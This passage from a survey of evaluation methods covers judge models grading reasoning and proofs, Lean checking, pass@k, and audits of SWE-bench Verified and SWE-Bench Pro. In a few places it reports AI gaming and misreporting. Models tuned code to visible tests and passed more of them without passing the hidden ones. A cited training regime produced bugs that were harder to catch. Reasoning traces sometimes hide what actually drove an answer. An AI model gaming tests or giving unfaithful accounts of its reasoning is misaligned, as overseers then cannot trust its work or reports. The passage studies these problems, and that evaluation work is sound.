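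Bad reasoning is also harder to notice when the answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on competition solutions in which people had labelled the errors. The model detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong final answers and 83% of those with right ones. Question writers can reduce the problem by choosing numbers for which common mistakes give wrong answers.

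### Grading whole proofs

Olympiad graders mark proofs from 0 to 7, with partial credit for progress. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judge models can do this. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors that should lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked each of the 48 resulting flawed or partly flawed proofs.

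They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but penalizes large disagreements more:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij · O_ij / Σ w_ij · E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

O_ij is how often one grader gives mark i and the other gives mark j, and E_ij is how often that pair would occur by chance. A one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/49, and a seven-point disagreement has a weight of 1.

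Agreement between the experts was 0.76, and 85% of their marks were within a point of each other. Judge models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. With only the problem and the proof, none exceeded 0.53, because the judge had to solve the problem as well as grade the proof. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

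Several judges also gave marks that were far too high. With the full material and a standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Ospanov and colleagues reduced some of these errors by having the judge write a defence of every possible mark and then rate how fair each defence was. Their method gives more ratings to marks that have done well so far or have had few ratings. It raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek's stayed at the 0.66 it had already reached with a better prompt and 16 attempts.

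These results seem to conflict with *The Open Proof Corpus*, in which GPT-5 judged proofs correctly 90.8% of the time, about as well as people. But GPT-5 only had to decide there whether a proof was correct, not how many points it deserved. Ospanov and colleagues also designed their errors to be subtle, and 48 proofs are a small sample. A strong judge model therefore seems more reliable at judging whether a proof is valid than at awarding partial credit.

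*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes how partial credit goes wrong on university-level proofs. A judge model may miss a fatal error, or identify it and still award generous marks for the rest of the proof. One proof about graphs required the graph to be connected but didn't state this assumption. The human expert gave it 0.5 out of 1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and didn't mention the omission.

Stricter instructions can rule out partial credit. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to read from the beginning, stop at the first incorrect or unjustified step and quote it. A proof with any such step counts as incorrect.

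Cost is another obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the team tried cheaper judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, but gave up on them because they were either too inaccurate or clearly biased in favour of certain models' proofs.

### Proof checkers

With a proof checker, nobody has to judge the steps. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the statement and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. Here are three statements based on the pens problem:

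```lean
example : 12 * 6 - 12 * 6 / 4 = 54 := rfl  -- accepted
example : 12 * 6 = 74 := rfl               -- rejected
example : 74 / 4 = 18 := rfl               -- accepted
```

With `rfl`, Lean checks that both sides compute to the same value. It rejects the first step of the faulty trace, however confident the surrounding wording is. It accepts the last statement because it treats the numbers as whole numbers, and whole-number division drops the remainder. A reader who took the slash for ordinary division would think Lean had confirmed something false.

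We therefore still need to check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The same problem arises with programs. If someone defined the median as the element at position n // 2 of the sorted list, they could give a valid proof that the earlier Answer A is correct, because the definition would contain the same mistake. *VeriBench launch*, a post introducing a benchmark for translating Python into Lean, distinguishes code that only looks formal from code that captures the intended guarantee. In its example, a theorem that an addition function is correct for all natural numbers gets more credit than a few worked cases.

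Lean can also test single steps. *ProofGap* (2026) turns steps of ordinary written solutions into formal statements for models to prove. For 280 exercises, it pairs one such step with the whole exercise and allows eight attempts at each. This shows whether a model that fails an exercise can still prove a step within it. A person or a model still has to translate the steps correctly, and much of what people ask language models has no useful formal version.

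### Reasoning about code

Running a program gives an exact check of its output, but the reasoning behind it is harder to assess. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built CodeRQ-Bench to test how well automatic methods assess that reasoning. The benchmark contains 732 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, with expert labels for whether the reasoning is correct. The team tested six existing methods and its own, VERA. The figures below are AUCs for telling correct traces from incorrect ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

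| Task | Traces | Best existing method | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 230 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fixing reported issues | 111 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Summarizing code | 139 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Detecting bugs | 252 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

No existing method was the best at every task, and some did slightly worse than guessing. When Li and colleagues examined the mistakes of three of the methods, they found 709 incorrect traces with high scores and 360 correct traces with low scores.

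Many of the missed errors were false claims that sounded plausible. One trace, for a function that resets Python's logging system, began by calling `logging.shutdown()`. According to the Python documentation, that call should be made only when a program exits, and nothing should use the logging system afterwards. CaSE, an existing method, still approved all ten steps and gave the trace its highest score. VERA, whose judge model can search the web for such facts, gave it 0.33 out of 1. Without the search, VERA's AUC on reported issues fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

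Other mistakes came from combining the step scores. In one correct trace about a bug, CaSE gave full marks to 16 of 18 steps and zero to the other two, which were only section headings. The whole trace then got 1 out of 3. Taking the lowest step score can fail a good trace over one misjudged step, while averaging can give a high score to a trace with a fatal error if most of its steps are correct.

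VERA's scores are still modest, and they may overstate how well it separates bad reasoning from bad answers. On the function-writing task, each method's results are identical whether the team compares its scores with the reasoning labels or the final-program labels. The two sets of labels seem to match, so a method could do well on this task by judging only the program. The judge models were also old (VERA used GPT-4o-mini), and a current one would probably miss fewer errors.

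A more exact approach is to ask models questions whose answers a computer can determine. *CoRE*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, tests whether models can work out the intermediate states of a running program as well as its output. It also checks whether a model's predictions stay consistent across different programs that do the same thing.

### Reasoning quality in preference pairs

Developers can also use scores for reasoning to choose training data. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, had a judge model rate mathematical traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

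- factuality: the trace uses the values and conditions in the problem
- strategy coherence: the overall plan makes sense
- step coherence: each step follows from the previous one
- computational precision: the calculations are right
- signal-to-noise: the trace contains little repetition or irrelevant material

The faulty pens trace should score well on its plan and badly on its calculations.

The team then used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of traces. In each pair, the preferred trace came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one of the qualities came within 0.65 points of that accuracy. Across tasks and sample sizes, step coherence was the most reliable quality for selecting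 pairs.

In another experiment, the team kept the weak model for the rejected traces but used stronger models for the preferred ones. The average gap in step coherence between the two sets grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Later accuracy in science and programming rose steadily, but accuracy in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed. The gaps in all five qualities widened, so the gains are hard to attribute to step coherence in particular.

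The team also tested how much the final answers mattered. It built pairs from one model's traces on 3,500 problems, with every combination of right and wrong answers. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but accuracy rose even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

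Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The same model generated both traces in each pair, and the team sorted them by their answers, so there is no clear reason to expect better reasoning in a preferred trace whose answer was wrong. The gains of one or two points could also come from something common to all four kinds of pair, such as further training on mathematical traces.

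### Whether labels for errors are reliable

Researchers often sort wrong traces into categories and compare how often each model makes each kind of error. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested one such scheme on 12 models that solved word problems in 11 languages. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a required part of the problem but then drops or misapplies it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that affects the steps after it. Some errors could fit both categories, such as when a model identifies that a quarter of the pens are removed, correctly calculates 72 and then fails to subtract.

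A judge model found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the 1,546 failures. To give each failure a single label, a program tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common in 11 of them when the program started with drift. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Counting each failure under every category it shows evidence of avoids this dependence on order.

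Beesetty also had native speakers check 179 of the traces. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge model on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on which failures were collapse (kappa 0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly consistently on collapse (kappa 0.659), which suggests that the low agreement with the judge wasn't because the category is too vague.

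Beesetty then gave the same judge model the people's instructions, which included a narrower definition and an example. Its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so the earlier disagreement was largely due to the original prompt. However, both groups of people saw the same example, and they might have agreed less if it had been different.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty problems. In one, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The translated text supports an answer of 11%, while the official answer is 89%. The judge model labelled most of the resulting wrong answers as collapse, although many of the models had reasoned correctly about the text they were given.

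*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which people agreed closely and judge models agreed much less. The paper studies quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six categories with a kappa of 0.906. They disagreed only about whether a right answer had sound reasoning or was "hollow", meaning the trace skipped steps or couldn't be verified. Two judge models gave the same label to only 71.3% of 600 outputs. The judges agreed on none of the 36 cases of "confidence snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning.

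One of the study's main findings is that, in the smallest model, snowballing fell from 15.8% of failures to almost none after compression to 4 bits, while skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. The lack of a second judge to confirm the labels undermines this finding, because the change could be in the model's reasoning or in the judge's labelling.

The labels for hollow answers are more reliable, with 82.2% agreement between judges. The rate of hollow answers ranged from 10.6% to 32.0%, depending on the model and the number of bits. Very few answers to arithmetic problems were hollow, perhaps because these problems force a model to write out its steps, whereas a model can sometimes answer a science question from memory. Oladri and colleagues report that 4-bit compression greatly reduced hollow answers in the two Llama models. But 4-bit compression can't be the cause in the 8-billion-parameter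 model, because the rate had already fallen from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits, and was 13.6% at 4 bits.

### When a valid solution loses marks

Step scoring can penalize a correct solution for using an unusual method. If a quarter of the pens are gone, three quarters of the 12 boxes remain, which is 9 boxes, and 9 × 6 = 54 pens. This solution never calculates the original total of 72 or the 18 pens removed, so a grader who looks for those numbers would wrongly mark it down.

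The risk is greatest when a method scores a trace by its similarity to a reference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, do this with a model that estimates whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They record how uncertain the estimate is for each pair of steps in a trace, then score how closely the resulting pattern matches that of a reference people preferred, with 100 for a perfect match.

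Across eight models, the average score correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on MATH, but the scores differed little. Falcon-7B, which solved 1% of the MATH problems, scored 76.0, and DeepSeek-R1, which solved 97%, scored 84.0. Under this method, a valid solution could lose marks if its structure differs from that of the standard solution. The faulty pens trace might lose few marks because it has the same structure as the standard solution.

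Ospanov and colleagues found that most judges graded worse without a reference, so removing it isn't a good remedy. Better instructions may help. *QED-Nano* (2026), a report on training a small model to write proofs, includes a grading prompt that puts mathematical validity first and treats the reference as one sufficient proof among others, so a proof may use other techniques or order its steps differently.

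A strict search for the first error can also penalize a model for trying out ideas. It would fail all eight traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* whose errors were exploratory or later repaired. That standard is reasonable for a finished proof but too harsh for exploratory reasoning. The people who labelled those traces disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

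Even a trace with no errors may not show how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because anyone can check the proof however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who reads traces to predict what a model will do next or to see what influenced it. If a model recommends a loan because of the applicant's name and then writes a sound argument about income, someone reading the argument won't learn that the next applicant's name could also affect the recommendation.

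Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that suggests an answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier results, including a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mention their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. According to the same summary, reasoning models are still more faithful than other models.

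Researchers disagree about what such tests measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply which argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might use a hint to choose between two methods, then accurately write out the one it used. The trace would be incomplete, but its steps would still have produced the answer. The paper also cites evidence that results depend on the classifier used to measure faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model matters too. The 20% figure is therefore specific to certain models and tests.

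Another test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a researcher replaces 72 with 76 in a correct solution to the pens problem and lets the model continue. If the model calculates with 76 and answers 57, the written total affected the answer. If it still answers 54, it either ignored the written total or corrected it without saying so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* injects errors in this way and finds that the effect of the trace depends on the difficulty of the task. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) scores traces by whether changing important steps changes the answer.

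A low score on such a test isn't always bad for the user. A model that still answers 54 rather than 57 after someone inserts a wrong total has given the right answer. But its written steps are then poor evidence of how it reached that answer, even if a grader would approve every one.

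## Testing code by running it

Running a program against tests can check it without anyone reading the reasoning behind it, and this seems to depend less on opinion than a vote or a rubric does. But someone still has to choose the inputs and decide what the correct outputs are, and mistakes in those choices can change a score by more than the gap between the models being compared.

### From task to verdict

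In the simplest coding benchmarks, the model writes a single function. It receives the function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, as in the earlier request for a median. The evaluator's software puts the model's program into a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and runs it on hidden tests. The program passes if every test succeeds.

The code runs in a sandbox because nobody has checked it beforehand. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built a sandbox that stops programs from altering the host machine or sending data over the network. Isolation also keeps the code being tested from affecting the verdict on it. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early repair experiments on the PHP interpreter in which the altered interpreter was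 used to help judge its own tests.

The tests stay hidden because a model that sees them may write a program that passes them but fails on other inputs. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which models revised their code against visible, tool-generated tests. After the revisions, the number of programs that passed the visible tests rose by 22 for each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the number that also passed the hidden evaluation rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

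Newer benchmarks mostly set tasks in a repository, a software project's full set of files. The model gets the project as it stood on some past date, along with an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that the patched code must pass. The first set fails on the original code, while the second, the regression tests, already passes on it.

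Suppose a project contains the earlier Answer A, and a user reports that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] comes out as 3. A test that expects 2.5 must start to pass, and a test that expects 2 for [1, 2, 3] must go on passing. Now suppose a model changes the last line to this:

```python
return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

The function now returns 2.5 for the four numbers but 1.5 for [1, 2, 3]. The patch fixes the reported fault but breaks something that worked, so it fails. Passing both sets of tests shows only that a patch behaves correctly on those tests, and a project's maintainers may still have reasons to reject it.

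### Several attempts at one problem

A model can write a different program each time it receives the same request, so evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. They could estimate pass@5 by drawing five attempts per problem and noting whether any of them passed. That gives only a yes or a no for each problem, and the total would vary a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of attempts n, count the c that pass, and calculate

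pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, gives 0.832.

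The simpler formula requires the model's exact pass rate. Here 0.30 is an estimate from ten attempts, and using an estimate makes the result too low on average. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 30%, its true pass@5 is 0.832. Over many runs of ten attempts, the simpler formula averages about 0.76, while the estimator from Chen and colleagues averages 0.832. Their estimator gives 0.917 for a run with three passes, which is too high for this problem, but lower estimates from runs with fewer passes offset it.

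A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt works. Codex-S, an early code model, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when at least one of 100 attempts had to work. When Chen and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest average probability per token, without using tests, it solved 44.5%. The best sampling settings also depend on k. More random sampling helps pass@100 because only one of the varied attempts has to work. Training can also move pass@1 and pass@k in different directions, so a score is hard to interpret without its k.

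### From single functions to whole projects

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in this form with HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues suspected that so few tests were missing errors. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test.

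Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764 tests per problem. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs, and a program then randomly changed them, for example by removing or repeating items in a list. The expected output came from a reference solution. One such change would be enough to expose the error in Answer A, since removing an item from [1, 2, 3] can give [1, 2], whose median is 1.5, but Answer A returns 2. Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions that every input had to meet, such as being a positive number. Otherwise a program could fail on an input for which the task defines no right answer, such as an empty list when the task is to find the median.

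Adding more tests to HumanEval lowered pass@k, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on k. It also changed the ranking of models. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT on the new tests, although they had scored no better than it on the original ones. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions also turned out to be wrong.

HumanEval is now little used to evaluate leading models, though small studies still use the extended version. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), an experiment on prompts, uses it with one attempt per problem and reports only pass@1. SWE-bench, released in 2023, moved attention to repositories. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects (Martinez and Franch, *What's in a Benchmark?*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, and its leaderboard had 133 entries by September 2025, more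 than half of them from companies. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several languages, and 731 of its tasks are public.

Developers have since switched benchmarks again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 42.8% and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Its table omits both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. InfoQ (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on two other benchmarks, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. The older benchmarks still deserve attention because researchers have audited them closely, and newer ones can have the same faults.

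### What imperfect tests do to a score

Suppose a share q of a model's programs is correct. The tests accept a share a of the correct programs and a share b of the wrong ones, so b is the rate of false passes and 1 − a the rate of false fails. The model's score is then

observed pass rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose 95% of correct programs pass the tests. If 60% of a model's programs are correct and 15% of its wrong ones pass, it scores 63%. A worse model, with only 55% of its programs correct, scores 66% if 30% of its wrong ones pass. About one in ten of the first model's passing programs is wrong, compared with about one in five of the second's.

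If the tests have equal error rates on two models' programs, they only narrow the measured gap between the models, as with the judge models' errors described earlier. The order can reverse only if the error rates differ. That could happen if one model's bugs are harder to catch, as they were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training had rewarded the model for passing two easy tests.

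Four faults account for most of the trouble, and they do not all push the score the same way:

| Fault | What it would look like for the median | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests | The tests import a helper called `middle_pair`, which the request never mentions | Lowers a, so the score is too low |
| Thin tests | The tests try only lists of odd length | Raises b, so the score is too high |
| Vague prompt | The request says nothing about empty lists, but the tests expect `None` | Lowers a, so the score is too low |
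| Leaked solution | The reference solution was in the model's training text | Raises q on these tasks but not on new ones, so the score is too high |

When a benchmark's faults push scores in opposite directions, the average can look plausible while the ranking of models is wrong. Strict tests also favour whichever model has seen the most of the benchmark, because a model that has memorised a leaked reference solution can reproduce the function name the test requires, such as `middle_pair`.

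### Wrong patches that passed

In *SWE-ABS* (March 2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for false passes on SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 leaderboard entries included 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the researchers reran all of them on a harder set of tests.

GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages. It began with tests for the reported issue and loosened any that depended on details of the reference patch, the fix the project's developers had made. A program then traced which lines of code the patch affected, and GPT-5 added tests for any that no test had reached. In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote mutants, plausible patches with a subtle change. Three models voted on whether each mutant still did the same thing as the reference patch. GPT-5 then added tests to catch faulty mutants that had passed and relaxed tests that equivalent mutants had failed.

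The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 after the first stage alone. Tests that ran every affected line had therefore missed many faults, because running a line doesn't help if no test checks what it produced. The average entry lost 14.6 points, and all 30 changed rank.

The top entry fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth, while the second-place entry fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. The order reversed because the original tests had accepted more wrong patches from the leader than from its nearest rival, as in the invented example above.

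New tests can be too strict, however. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can lower the pass rate for a fixed set of patches but never raise it, so a fall doesn't show that the new tests are right. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrections.

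It is harder to say whether each rejected patch is wrong. The main example in *SWE-ABS* concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed them. The new tests use a numeric password, and those patches fail. A developer could reasonably object that the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which suggests that most of the faults were more serious than this one.

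In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers compared 877 passing patches with the reference patches on generated inputs and found that 260 behaved differently. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

### Correct patches that failed

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that looked for the opposite fault in the same benchmark. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

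One strict test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint read type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a working solution that uses another name fails at the import. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three issues at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even when they made the fix they had been asked for.

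OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so 59.4% is a poor estimate of the share of faulty tasks in the rest of the benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published result was already 80.9%.

OpenAI's finding that the tests reject good patches is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that they accept bad ones. Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, while OpenAI examined tasks that a model had failed, which can reveal wrongly rejected patches but not wrongly accepted ones.

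The other reason OpenAI gave for dropping the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen its tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

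To see how widespread this exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 knew the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw out details. Judge models checked the answers and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word when given a task's number and a short hint about the subject. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the exposure raised scores, and a model may recall a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

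Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI still runs it, but leaves out 16 tasks and uses only the 484 that work reliably on its own computers. Results can also depend on the systems that run the tests and read their output. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified, with no change to any test.

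### The replacement

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, which The Decoder reports as Claude Fable 5's score. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

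An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks, along with the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied typical failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each task, starting from the description, the tests and the reference patch. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

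The faults were overly strict tests, tests that checked too little, vague prompts and misleading prompts. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals omit any faults there.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 to be sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Thin tests could explain some of these passes, but too few tasks have that label to explain them all. In the other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

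OpenAI has a stake in how SWE-Bench Pro is judged, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on it, against 80.3% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But Yu and colleagues had already independently found weak tests in the benchmark. On 150 of its tasks, their stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The average for the whole benchmark would differ, because they had picked tasks that at least one system had passed, but the result shows that a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests.

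### When models write the tests

Having models write better tests seems an obvious solution, and coding agents already write tests to check their own patches. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how good such tests are. The benchmark has 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, along with 82,579 patches by coding agents, of which 27,749 had passed the official tests and 54,830 had failed.

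A set of generated tests has to meet three criteria on each task. It must fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, accept every correct patch, and reject every wrong one. Lu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of model and agent software. These are the results for three of them, in percent:

| Model that wrote the tests | Recognized the reference fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks meeting all three criteria |
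|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on the combined measure, at 9.21%, though its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Its tests rejected the most wrong patches but also half of the correct ones, so a developer who used them to filter patches would lose a lot of good work. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones, but the model met all three criteria on only 5.5% of tasks.

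The combined measure is very demanding because a task has about 133 patches on average, and misclassifying even one fails the task. Tests that classified each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 133 right on only 26% of tasks. The shares of patches accepted and rejected therefore better indicate how useful the tests are in practice.

The labels come from the official tests, so any faults in those tests carry over to the benchmark. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict, but some disagreements with the labels are still debatable. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its configuration listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted a patch labelled wrong because they didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also rejected a patch labelled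 correct because they required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. The issue specifies neither behaviour.

Lu and colleagues also used these measures to choose training examples. They took a 30-billion-parameter model they had already trained to repair code and trained it further on examples of test writing. With the largest set of examples, the share of tasks meeting all three criteria rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the average pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. For the same amount of data, choosing examples by how well the tests judged many patches, rather than just the reference patch, added only 0.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the gain in repair therefore seems to come from training on test writing.

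### Repairing a test

One advantage of execution-based tests is that people can find and fix their faults. Anyone can read the Pylint test, see that it requires a name nobody asked for, and rewrite it to check the behaviour. They can then run the new test on the old patches without having a model write new ones. Yu and colleagues rescored 30 systems this way, at a cost of about $5 for each task on which the new tests caught a problem.

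A vote records only which answer won, so an evaluator can seldom tell whether it was mistaken. Evaluators can correct a whole set of votes for a known bias, such as a preference for length, but this doesn't identify which individual votes were wrong. Running a judge model again with new instructions only adds a second opinion.

Repairing a test still depends on people agreeing about what the program should do. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. When a description leaves a case unspecified, a stricter test accepts only one reading, and programs that follow another fail.

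Careful review doesn't catch every faulty task. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers independently examine each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, but at least 82 of those later proved faulty. Better tests also don't help if a model has already seen the solution. Avoiding that problem requires new tasks, but a model may score lower on them only because they are harder.

OpenAI has stopped relying on both benchmarks rather than repairing them. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were written to check one particular change. Writing such tasks takes far more skilled work than collecting votes.

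## Judging code that already passes its tests

Even well-chosen tests cover only part of what developers want from code. Here is a third way to write the median function:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs.sort()
    n = len(xs)
    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

This version returns 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so it passes both earlier tests. But `xs.sort()` rearranges the caller's list, which could break later code that needs the original order. A reviewer might also ask why a project needs the function, since Python's standard library already has one. Other programs pass their tests but run slowly, leave a security hole or violate instructions about how to write the code.

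### What maintainers accept

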